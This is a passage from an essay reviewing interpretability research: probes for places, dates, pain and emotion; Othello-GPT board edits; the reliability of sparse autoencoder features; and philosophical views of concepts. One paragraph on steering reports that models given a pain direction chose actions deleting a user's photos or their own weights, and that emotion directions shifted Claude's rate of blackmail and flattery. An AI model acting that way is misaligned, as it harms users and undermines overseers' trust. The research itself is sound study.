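Barenholtz therefore measured how well each probe ordered items within each group. He subtracted the group averages from both the predictions and the true values, then correlated what was left. For latitude within countries, the correlation was 0.35 for the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2, 0.20 for Pythia with 2.8 billion parameters, and 0.06 for GloVe. For years within centuries, no representation exceeded 0.12. Replacing each of Llama-2's predictions with the average of its predictions for the true country raised the R² for latitude from 0.88 to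 0.93. So most of the language models' advantage comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century.

Richer word associations should make it easier to decode which country a place is in or which century a person lived in, because places in one country share a language, a currency and institutions, and people from one century share events and vocabulary. But these shared words are little help in telling which of two French towns is further north.

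However, the low correlations understate the information in Llama-2's activations. Ordering towns correctly within a country barely reduces the error of a probe trained on the whole world, because differences within countries make up only 3 or 4 per cent of the variation. Barenholtz removed from the activations everything that a linear map could predict from the country, then trained new probes on the remainder. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When he also removed what the static vectors could predict, it fell only to 0.46 and 0.39. Llama-2 therefore has some information about position within countries that averaged word vectors don't supply, at least not in a linear form. After the same two steps, probes could recover almost no ordering of people within centuries.

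A model that places people in the right century could have a coarse timeline, if it also has the centuries in order. A probe can't show this if its training labels supply the order, so Barenholtz left whole continents and long periods out of the training data. Probes on every representation predicted coordinates on the omitted continents worse than a constant guess would have. For the omitted periods, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2 and 0.11 for Pythia, but negative for the static vectors. This suggests that the language models have a weak timeline that the static vectors lack.

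The failure on continents is harder to interpret. A linear probe can extend a map to a missing continent only if the model's map is flat. Word statistics predict curved maps, on which a probe would misplace a missing continent even if the model had every place in the right relative position.

### Vectors for things instead of names

Averaged word vectors have another handicap, which is that they can't tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Wikipedia2Vec, a method related to word2vec, gives every Wikipedia article its own static vector, trained to predict the words around links to that article and the other articles it is linked with. Barenholtz compared these entity vectors with the other representations on the places and people that have one:

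| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Median error, places | R², year of death | Median error, years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.65 | 150 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, entity vectors | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.74 | 124 |
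| Llama-2, 7 billion | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 |

A probe predicts year of death more accurately from the entity vectors than from Pythia, and about as accurately as from Llama-2. Each vector is a fixed record of the words and links around a person and doesn't use context or layers of processing, so such a record is enough to reproduce nearly all of the probe's performance on the language models.

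For places, the entity vectors have the same R² as Pythia, but their typical error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors can cancel Pythia's advantage of being closer most of the time. Llama-2 is ahead on both measures.

The comparison also favours the entity vectors in one respect, because each is already matched to the correct entity, while a language model has to work out from the name which Paris is meant. The vectors were trained on Wikipedia, which also supplied the list of places. Barenholtz uses them only to show that fixed associations can carry this much information. He tested no language model larger than seven billion parameters, and a larger one may do better at the finer ordering that static vectors do badly.

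The probes therefore give little reason to think that a model of this size has more information about dates than word associations supply. They give some reason to think so for places, but the extra precision there might come from richer associations, since static vectors record word use only crudely.

### Pain and emotion without the words

Researchers have also decoded states such as pain and emotion, sometimes to investigate whether models might have them. Barenholtz reports that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for a "pain axis" in 25 open language models. Their main set has 100 sentences about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger. I feel:", and 100 controls about things such as fear, other bad feelings and neutral events. The pain direction is roughly the average activation for the pain sentences minus the average for the controls.

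The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen pain sentence scores higher on the direction than a randomly chosen control, so chance is 0.5. On sentences not used to build the direction, the language models had AUCs between 0.91 and 1.00. Static embeddings, averaged over the words of each sentence, had AUCs between 0.85 and 0.88, and a keyword-only baseline had an AUC of 0.73.

The language models clearly outperformed the static vectors on a test of separating pain from descriptions of intense pleasure. All the language models separated the two, while the static vectors scored only 0.66 to 0.71. The static vectors may reflect intensity as much as pain.

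The overlap that Tagliabue and colleagues found between the pain and fear directions depended on which sentences they subtracted to build the pain direction. They first subtracted controls that included frightening sentences, which automatically removes much of the overlap. The average overlap (the cosine of the angle between the directions) was only 0.12, which suggested that the direction was specific to pain. When they subtracted neutral sentences instead, the average rose to 0.58. Barenholtz found the same rise in static vectors, to between 0.54 and 0.61.

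Emotion is a similar case. Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), at Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character feels one of 171 emotions. The instructions forbade the emotion's name and its synonyms, so that the directions derived from the stories would reflect the emotion and not the word. Those stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that another model had written under the same instructions. Averaged word vectors separated each emotion from the other eleven with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88 and identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time.

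A story that is barred from using an emotion word can still use words that often appear with it. The published example for "desperate" is about a man who faces arrest, has lost his job and has been left by his wife. The vector for "desperate" already lies near those of many words in such a story. Directions built from the twelve emotion words alone, without any stories, reached an AUC of 0.75 to 0.80.

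Sofroniew and colleagues also used scenarios in which one quantity changes while the wording stays almost the same. Averaged word vectors barely differ between such scenarios, so these tests give much better evidence that the model represents more than the vocabulary of an emotion. Barenholtz recommends tests like these, in which the usual words suggest something different from the actual property.

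### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

Comparing probe scores cannot show whether a network uses what the probe finds. The clearest interventions come from a small transformer trained on the board game Othello. Two players, one black and one white, take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change to the player's colour.

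Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of squares, such as "A4", with no board and no rules. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01 per cent of the time. To rule out memorisation, they trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves, and its error rate was only 0.02 per cent.

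A nonlinear probe could read the contents of the squares from the activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent in an untrained network. It couldn't do this from averaged static vectors, because they would record which squares had been played but not the order of the moves, and the colours depend on that order.

Li and colleagues then edited the network's activations:

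1. Choose a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white.
2. Adjust the activation at the latest move until the probe reads the board with that one change.
3. Let the network compute the next layer, and repeat the adjustment there and in every later layer.
4. Compare the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the edited board, and count the wrong and missing moves.

Over 1,000 positions, the network averaged 0.12 errors after its activations were edited, against 2.68 without the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edited board was one that legal play could never produce, and the average was 0.06, against 2.59 without the edit. Those boards can't have appeared in its training, so the network must be combining the states of individual squares to find the legal moves.

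Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white had failed on this network, with error rates above 20 per cent. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that the probes had been trained to detect the wrong property. A linear probe trained to detect whether a disc belonged to the player about to move was right 99.6 per cent of the time at the best layer. A disc that belongs to that player is black on black's turns and white on white's. A disc's colour therefore depends on the combination of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, and a linear probe can't recover it from those two facts represented separately.

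With the right property, the edit only required adding a vector at each layer. Changing a disc's owner this way left 0.10 errors on average, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Making an occupied square look empty left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

### The board, or just the legal moves?

These experiments show that Othello-GPT uses the information the probes decode. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats them as a compelling example of an internal model of an external state, though later findings complicate this interpretation.

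One of them comes from Nanda and colleagues themselves. From about the middle of the game, the network often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than it had the whole board right, so it can't be deriving those moves from the finished board. Yet editing the network's representation of the board in 1,000 late positions still worked, leaving 0.112 errors on average. The network seems to find legal moves both from the board and in at least one other way.

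*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe can decode the board even when the network has a single layer, so decoding doesn't require the network to reconstruct the game over many layers. Other researchers have concluded that the network relies on a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local rules, instead of one compact procedure. Local rules can still produce a representation of the board that later layers use.

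In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection. They argue that a network that has learned the board should use it when learning something new. To test this, they trained their own networks on Othello, then trained them further on small sets of examples in which each board had a random label of 0 or 1. Two games can reach the same board by different moves, and a network that relied on the board would give both games the same label.

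Training on Othello did not make the transformer's predictions agree more often across pairs of games with the same board. The rate was 0.703, against 0.708 for a transformer that started from random weights. The trained transformer was also worse at telling different boards apart (0.624 against 0.843), and it was especially likely to confuse boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to write out the whole board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. They conclude that it recovers "enough of" the board to find those moves.

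The two sets of results are compatible. Li and colleagues and Nanda and colleagues judged their edits only by the legal moves that followed, and the network does use the state of the squares to compute those moves. Vafa and colleagues devised a stricter test, which requires the same information to be ready for use on any other question about the board, such as who has more discs. A network could pass the first test and fail the second if its board features are used only to compute moves and further training on a few examples doesn't connect them to anything else.

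So the first three claims hold for Othello-GPT, and the fourth holds in a narrow sense. The network uses the decoded signal as information about which discs could be trapped, but there is no good evidence that it uses the signal as information about the board in general.

### Steering dates, pain and emotion

Interventions on dates in language models have been much smaller in scale. Gurnee and Tegmark found a neuron in the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 whose activity had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model prompts saying that a work "was written in 19" and fixed the neuron at different values. This could change the decade the model predicted for one song, one film and one book.

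They also set single neurons to zero and listed the ten places in a sample of Wikipedia where this made the next token hardest to predict. For one space neuron, most were descriptions of climate where the next token gave the climate class, which should depend on location. For another time neuron, most were sentences about pop singles where the next token began an album title. Several of these sentences already gave the date, such as November 1992, so the neuron seems to help the model predict what people were recording around then as well as when it was. Ten extreme cases can't measure how the model usually uses a neuron, but they show that a neuron that tracks dates can also help predict other things.

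Interventions on pain and emotion had more striking effects. When Tagliabue and colleagues added the pain direction to the activations, models produced first-person statements of worthlessness and failure. Some chose actions that would delete a user's photos or the model's own weights. Sofroniew and colleagues report that emotion directions in Claude causally influence its output, including how often it uses blackmail or flattery. Barenholtz accepts that his comparison with static embeddings doesn't address these results.

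These results are good evidence that the models use the directions. It is less clear whether the models use them as information about pain or desperation, because a direction could work by making certain words more likely. Text full of words like "hurt" and "worthless" tends to continue with similar words, and Sun and colleagues (2026) have proposed that emotion directions act through words in this way. That easily explains the statements of worthlessness. It explains blackmail less well, because blackmail is a choice of action rather than tone, though stories in which desperate people do desperate things are common enough in the training text to link a desperate tone to such actions.

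*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) criticises the study of Claude on other grounds. It argues that emotions in animals and people reorganise attention, the speed of decisions and motivation, while Claude's representations change its output without doing this. This counts against saying that Claude has emotions, and Sofroniew and colleagues don't claim that it feels any. But a person can predict what a desperate man will do without being desperate. In the same way, a model could use information about desperation, as information about desperation, without anything in it working like the emotion.

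## Are the features found by sparse autoencoders the model's own?

Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no list of properties, but this may not bring its results closer to what the model itself represents. The autoencoder is a second neural network with its own starting weights, training text and loss, and the directions it finds may depend as much on these as on the model.

### From activation to dictionary entry

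To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers run text through a model and record the activations of one layer, leaving the model unchanged. An encoder turns each activation h into a much longer list of numbers, the sparse code z. A decoder then turns the code back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space and forms one entry in the dictionary. The number z_i is the strength of entry i for this input. Training minimises

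L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, which pushes most of the numbers in the code to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. A common alternative, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in the code.

The sparsity penalty can lead an autoencoder to learn entries for combinations of properties that the model tracks separately. Suppose a layer has two dimensions, one for red things and one for cars, and a red car produces the activation (3, 4). The entries (1, 0) and (0, 1) reproduce this activation with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of 7λ. A single entry in the direction (0.6, 0.8) reproduces it with a strength of 5, for a penalty of 5λ. If red cars are common in the text, training therefore favours a "red car" entry.

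The entries come without names, so in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) labelled them in the usual way. They gave a language model up to 15 passages that most strongly activated an entry and asked for a short description. Another copy of the language model used the description to predict whether each of 100 passages would activate the entry, and half of them did. The entry's interpretability score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing would score 0.5. A high score means that the description fits the entry, but doesn't show that the model being studied uses the entry.

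### Claude and the Golden Gate Bridge

Early sparse autoencoders were trained on very small language models. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million entries, on a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. One entry was active when the text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers fixed its activation at ten times its normal maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge.

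Many features responded to the same thing in several languages, and some also responded to images of it. The responses to images are better evidence than the descriptions that the features are the model's own, because the autoencoder was trained only on text. It couldn't have learned to connect the name of a bridge with a photograph of it, so the connection must have come from Claude.

Templeton and colleagues also found that how often something appeared in the data predicted whether it would have its own dictionary entry. They estimated that something appearing once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion entries in use. This is a limit of the dictionary, not of Claude, which could list all the boroughs of London even though the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60 per cent of them.

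### Dictionaries for untrained networks

If interpretable entries reflect what a model has learned, a dictionary for an untrained network should have few of them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several versions that had random weights. As a control, they replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. They scored 100 entries from each dictionary for interpretability.

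In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. In the smallest model, the random versions scored lower than the trained one. So, at least for large models, a good average score does not show that the entries come from anything the model learned.

One possible explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is absent from most positions. Suppose the input to a layer is a sum of a few directions, h = Dz. Multiplying it by a matrix of random weights R gives RDz, which has new directions but the same sparse code z, so an autoencoder can still recover the code. Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that this structure can survive a random ReLU layer and may even become sharper. In an untrained Pythia, one entry responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". Such entries require only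 that each token starts from the same vector every time it appears, which the control prevented.

Another measure, the entropy of the tokens an entry responds to, did separate the trained networks from the random ones. It is zero if the entry responds to a single token, such as "papers", and 2.08 if it responds equally to eight different tokens. Entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones in trained models but tended to stay low in the random versions. Only the trained models had entries that responded to a wide range of tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

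### Nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model but restricted what the autoencoder could learn. In one version, every direction in the decoder had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. These dictionaries scored almost as well as ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on predicting a property, such as the topic of a news story, from a single entry (0.69 against 0.72).

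They did equally well at editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). In this test, the experimenter replaces part of the code for "Paris" with the code for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model say that Paris is in Japan without changing its other answers, such as that people there speak French.

However, a cosine of 0.8 leaves a lot of room for learning, because each direction can turn by 37 degrees. A direction that starts out perpendicular to a useful one can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it. For comparison, two random directions in this layer of Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

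Dictionaries whose directions stayed fixed are a fairer baseline, and they did worse. For one kind of autoencoder, the explained variance (the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction preserves) fell from 0.85 to 0.58. For another, the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.60. Learning the directions therefore helps with reconstruction and editing. But it made little difference to predicting a property from one entry, where both kinds of dictionary scored 0.70 at one setting. With 73,728 entries to choose from, one will often match a property by chance.

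Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and some very rare. All four kinds of autoencoder explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The autoencoders found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well even when most of the directions it learns are wrong.

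If a sparse autoencoder's entries were the units a model works with, a probe that uses a few of them should need fewer examples than a probe on the raw activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), including cases with few or mislabelled examples, and found no consistent advantage for the entries. This removes one practical reason to think that the entries are the model's units, though it doesn't prove that they are artificial.

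### The same data with different seeds

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same activations from Pythia-160M, in the same order, and varied only the random starting weights. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary of 32,768 entries. They paired the entries of the two dictionaries for the closest overall match, and counted a pair as shared if its directions had a cosine of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. With dictionaries four times as large, trained on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

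Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of entries found in a single autoencoder. With nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the entries in each still appeared in no other. Some of these entries had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up activation space, not a universal list of the features a model uses.

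Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each entry of one dictionary reappeared in the others. About 52 per cent of entries reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent reappeared in at most 5 per cent of them. On average, an entry reappeared in 75 per cent of the other runs. This is the figure to compare with Paulo and Belrose's 42 per cent, although the two studies differ in model, layer, dictionary size and matching rule.

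Removing the stable entries also damaged both the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable entries often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable entries more often mentioned phrases. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable entries fell sharply, even though many entries still had good interpretability scores. So stability reflects a difference between trained and untrained networks that interpretability scores can miss.

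The unstable entries point in different directions from run to run, but those directions lie in roughly the same subspace, so the entries are not just noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a single plane. The autoencoders nearly always found the other 80, but entries for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If real activations work the same way, the subspace comes from the model, but the directions an autoencoder picks within it depend on chance in its training.

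Some of the disagreement between runs may depend on how often an entry is active. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2026) found in experiments with artificial data that an entry learns a feature reliably when the entry is active about as often as the feature occurs. In their theory, a feature found in one input in 10,000 needs an entry active on between roughly one input in 10,000 and one in 100. This range is narrower when many features share few dimensions. Chen, Sheen and colleagues therefore trained groups of entries with different target activation rates, from 10 per cent down to 0.01 per cent. Separate runs then agreed with each other much more than separate runs of TopK did.

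### Co-occurrence enters twice

Co-occurrence first affects the directions a model forms when it trains on text. It then affects the autoencoder's dictionary, because the autoencoder trains on the model's activations on a sample of text in which some properties regularly appear together. The "red car" entry arises at this second stage.

So does feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024. Take a general property, the parent, and a more specific one that always comes with it, the child. Every occurrence of "lion" begins with L. Suppose that a model represents these properties with two perpendicular directions of length 1, so that "lamp" activates the first and "lion" activates both. Two dictionaries can reproduce the activations perfectly:

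| Dictionary | Code for "lamp" | Code for "lion" | Penalty for "lion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Starts with L" and "lion" separately | L = 1 | L = 1, lion = 1 | 2λ |
| "Starts with L" and a combined "lion" entry | L = 1 | combined = 1.41 | 1.41λ |

The penalty favours the second dictionary, in which the "starts with L" entry does not activate on "lion". Someone who read only that entry would conclude that the model does not represent the first letter of "lion", but a probe on the activation would easily detect it. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in their own dictionaries, though they note that the standard test may not suit the layers they studied.

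Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that dictionary entries can often be broken down further. They trained a second autoencoder on the entries of the first, and it split an entry for Einstein into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Larger dictionaries also contain entries that smaller ones lack, and some replace a general entry with several specific ones. Whether "Einstein" is one unit or three therefore depends on the size of the dictionary and the sparsity penalty, so we can't use the autoencoder's loss to determine which the model uses.

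The arrangement of the entries is equally hard to interpret. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found in *The Geometry of Concepts* that entries which are active together tend to lie near each other. This could reflect the model's training, since networks with limited space often give related words overlapping directions. It could also partly reflect the autoencoder, which learned its directions on text with the same co-occurrence patterns.

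The tendency isn't universal either. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained a dictionary of 32,000 entries on the image model DINOv2. The entries were active together but didn't form clear clusters.

Researchers could separate the two stages by keeping the model fixed and changing the text used to train the autoencoder. If they removed every mention of a red car from that text, and the "red car" entry disappeared while "red" and "car" remained, the combination would have come from the autoencoder's training. There is already some evidence that the choice of text matters. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Cho and colleagues in which autoencoders agreed more across random seeds when they were trained on text that the model itself had generated.

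### Curves cut into pieces

The circle of months is a different problem because it has no natural division into separate directions. Suppose that one dictionary covers the circle with three entries, centred on January, May and September, and another uses March, July and November. Both can reproduce every month. But each entry in one dictionary is 60 degrees from the nearest entry in the other, which gives a cosine of 0.5, so no entries match by the usual threshold.

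Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, propose this as one reason for the differences between seeds. A manifold here is a curved structure with few dimensions, such as a circle. They first checked that the curves in Llama 3.1 8B affect its output. When they gradually moved an activation from the average for "Wednesday" to the average for "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly.

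They then trained five kinds of autoencoder on the same layer. The autoencoders' dictionaries spread each curve over many partly redundant entries, whereas ideally one small group of entries would span the curve and be used for every point on it. On the curve for years, most dictionaries had some entries that responded to the last digit, and so became active every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. None of these entries represents the year by itself.

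To regroup the pieces, Bhalla and colleagues looked at which entries were active together. They faced the problem that two entries may co-occur because they describe parts of the same curve, or because a text about one thing tends to mention another. They used an Ising model, borrowed from physics:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ J_ij s_i s_j + Σ h_i s_i)

Here s_i is +1 if entry i is active and −1 if not, and h_i accounts for how often it is active. The coupling J_ij measures the link between entries i and j after accounting for all the others. Entries that are always active together have a positive coupling, while entries that cover different stretches of a curve have a negative one because they are seldom active together. A strong coupling of either sign suggests that the two entries belong to the same structure.

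These couplings correctly grouped the entries for colours, days and temperatures, but the angles between directions did not. This can be consistent with Li, Michaud and colleagues' finding that entries active together tend to be close, because a general tendency across a dictionary may fail for the few entries that divide up one curve. The couplings also revealed an unexpected structure related to uncertainty in scientific measurements. However, Bhalla and colleagues consider the regrouping unreliable because many entries respond to several things, and they treat it as a workaround until better methods exist.

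### The strong feature hypothesis

Some researchers hoped that a complete list of a model's features would let them check, for example, that it never lies. This assumes that a network's activity consists of features, each represented along a direction, so that a list of them and the connections between them would explain everything the network does. Lewis Smith questions this assumption in *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024). The evidence supports a weaker hypothesis well, that networks represent some properties along directions.

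An example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett shows how the strong hypothesis could fail. A programmer says that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. This may be a true and useful description of how the program plays, even though no part of the program stores that rule and the habit results from many other rules working together. A language model could likewise tend to flatter people without having a direction for flattery. An autoencoder would still produce a full dictionary from the model's activations, as it would from any set of activations, and nothing would show that the tendency was missing from the dictionary.

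The best reply is that some of the features are the model's own, even though no dictionary is a unique and complete list of them. The stable entries that Gerasimov and colleagues found recur in nearly every run, carry most of the information that matters for prediction, and largely disappear when the network is random. All of this would be hard to explain if dictionaries reflected only the autoencoder. Where individual entries are unstable, the model's real unit may be a subspace or a curve that different dictionaries divide differently.

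This reply answers the claim that the features are artefacts of the tool. It doesn't answer Smith's main objection, because even a perfectly stable dictionary could leave out a tendency that has no direction of its own. The evidence from stability is also limited, because all 96 autoencoders were trained on the same activations in the same order. The experiment therefore doesn't show which features would reappear if the activations came from different text.

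### What the model is ready to say

A sparse autoencoder selects directions that help to reconstruct activations using only a few directions at a time. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for representations that the model is ready to put into words. Its Jacobian lens measures an activation's effect on the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change, like the one that Merullo and colleagues averaged to study factual relations.

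The representations the lens picks out lie in a band of intermediate layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares them with the small part of human brain activity that people can describe, control and use in deliberate reasoning. The comparison draws on a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache helped develop. In their commentary on the work, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they say they exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the paper's authors while the research was still changing, partly in response to the exchange.

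This criterion has a clear advantage for deciding whether a feature is the model's own. The lens depends on the model's own path from activation to output, so no second network is involved whose penalty could merge "red" with "car". But the criterion covers only part of what a model represents. Pythia-160M, for example, uses features that mark the end of a phrase to help make a verb agree with a distant subject. These features affect its choice between "is" and "are", though the model may never be about to mention the end of a phrase. The criterion would leave them out, even though they are just as much the model's own. An untrained network also has a Jacobian, so the lens needs a control with random weights as much as an autoencoder does.

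### When to credit an entry to the model

A plausible label and a high interpretability score are not enough, since entries from random networks can have both. Before crediting a dictionary entry to the model, researchers should be able to show four things:

1. The entry reappears in dictionaries with other seeds, sizes and training text. If it doesn't, but the subspace or curve around it does, the credit should go to that larger structure.
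2. A dictionary for a random version of the network lacks a comparable entry. Otherwise the entry may only detect a token or reflect some other pattern already present in the input.
3. The label predicts when the entry is silent as well as when it is active. Testing "starts with L" on a full list of words beginning with L would expose absorption, which a list of the strongest examples would hide.
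4. Changing the entry changes the output as the label predicts, and does so better than changing entries from a dictionary with fixed random directions.

The Golden Gate Bridge entry does well on some of these tests. Strengthening it changed Claude's answers in a way that fits the label. The entry also responds to pictures of the bridge, and that response can't come from the dictionary's training, which used only text. But these results leave open whether another dictionary would have one entry for the bridge, or separate entries for San Francisco, suspension bridges and famous landmarks that are all active whenever the bridge comes up.

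## What would make a learned feature a concept?

If the Golden Gate Bridge entry passed every test for being Claude's own, Claude would have an internal state that tracks the bridge and affects its answers. Whether that state is a concept depends on what concepts are. *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023), an article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes three main views, on which concepts are mental representations, abilities or abstract objects. Each view implies a different test for whether a network has concepts.

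### Representations, abilities and senses

Most cognitive scientists think concepts are mental representations that make up thoughts. If Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, she may conclude that Dave is taller than Ben. On this view, each of her beliefs has parts that stand for the people and the relation, and she can draw the conclusion because the same part stands for Cathy in both premises. A network with concepts in this sense would need internal states that recur as parts of different thoughts.

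The main argument for this view is that it explains how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts, by building new ones from parts they already have. Daniel Dennett objected that most people believe zebras don't wear overcoats in the wild, although they have never considered it and so have presumably never represented it. A defender can answer that people work this out when asked, using what they already represent about zebras and overcoats. If that is right, a model could lack a direction for a particular fact and still have the concepts needed to think about it.

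On the second view, having the concept of a cat is being able to do certain things, such as tell cats from other animals and draw inferences about them. Michael Dummett defended this view with a regress argument. If understanding the word "cat" meant linking it to an inner symbol, we would have to explain what that symbol means, and the same problem would arise again. Critics reply that the abilities need an explanation, which will probably involve representations, and that the view does little to explain how people think new thoughts. Applied to a network, the view implies that whether it has a concept depends on what the whole system can do. A direction in activation space isn't an ability, though it could at most help give the model one.

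The third view is that concepts are senses, an idea that comes from Gottlob Frege. Someone can be surprised to learn that George Orwell was Eric Blair, but nobody is surprised that George Orwell was George Orwell. The two names therefore express different concepts of the same man. Defenders of this view point out that there may be concepts nobody will ever acquire, which is hard to understand if concepts are things in people's minds. Margolis and Laurence reply that a type of representation can exist without any instances, just as a sentence can exist that nobody has ever uttered. They also note that philosophers say people "grasp" senses but don't explain how anyone grasps an abstract object.

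If concepts are senses, it matters less that one feature responds to many descriptions of the same thing. A person could know the name "Golden Gate Bridge" and also know of an orange bridge in San Francisco, without realising that the name refers to that bridge. A feature that responds equally to both descriptions tracks the bridge but doesn't distinguish the two ways of thinking about it, so the model would need something else to do that.

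### Combining concepts into thoughts

The generality constraint, which Gareth Evans proposed in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982), applies whichever view is right. Under it, someone who can think that *a* is *F* must also be able to think that *a* is *G*, for any property *G* they have a concept of, and that *b* is *F*, for any *b* they can think about. For example, anyone who can think that the soup is salty and that the road is wet should also be able to think that the soup is wet and that the road is salty. Evans excluded combinations that make no sense, such as a salty Tuesday.

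The constraint explains why a thermometer has no concept of temperature. Its mercury column can indicate that the room is warm, but it can't contribute to the thought that Mars is cold or that the soup was warm yesterday. The constraint also explains why concepts are useful. With concepts for 100 subjects and 50 properties, a thinker can form 5,000 simple thoughts from 150 parts, while a system without reusable parts would need a separate state for each thought.

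Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made a related argument against neural networks in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They argued that this is because the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network that only activates features for John, Mary and loving doesn't represent their arrangement, so both thoughts produce the same activations. Adding vectors has the same problem, since the sum john + loves + mary doesn't depend on the order.

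A network can solve this problem by multiplying. Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the role of lover be (1, 0) and that of loved one (0, 1). Multiply each number in a person's vector by each number in the role's vector, which gives a two-by-two table, and add up the tables for the two people:

| Thought | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| John loves Mary | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Mary loves John | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

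The tables now differ, and the network can tell who does the loving from the first column, which is (1, 0) for John in the first table and (0, 1) for Mary in the second. Fodor and Pylyshyn could reply that this only uses neurons to build the structure they asked for. If so, their argument rules out simple sums of features, not neural networks in general.

Transformers also have other ways to keep the two thoughts apart, since they compute a separate activation for every token and have information about word order. Ordinary probes do little to show whether they succeed, because a probe usually detects something like "cat" rather than "the cat sat on the mat", as *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. The paper describes a probing method by Feng and colleagues (2024) that recovers lists of facts about a small imagined world, such as that Greg lives in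 Italy. The activations therefore contain information about who goes with which country, but as with other probes, this doesn't show that the model uses it.

### Harding's three conditions

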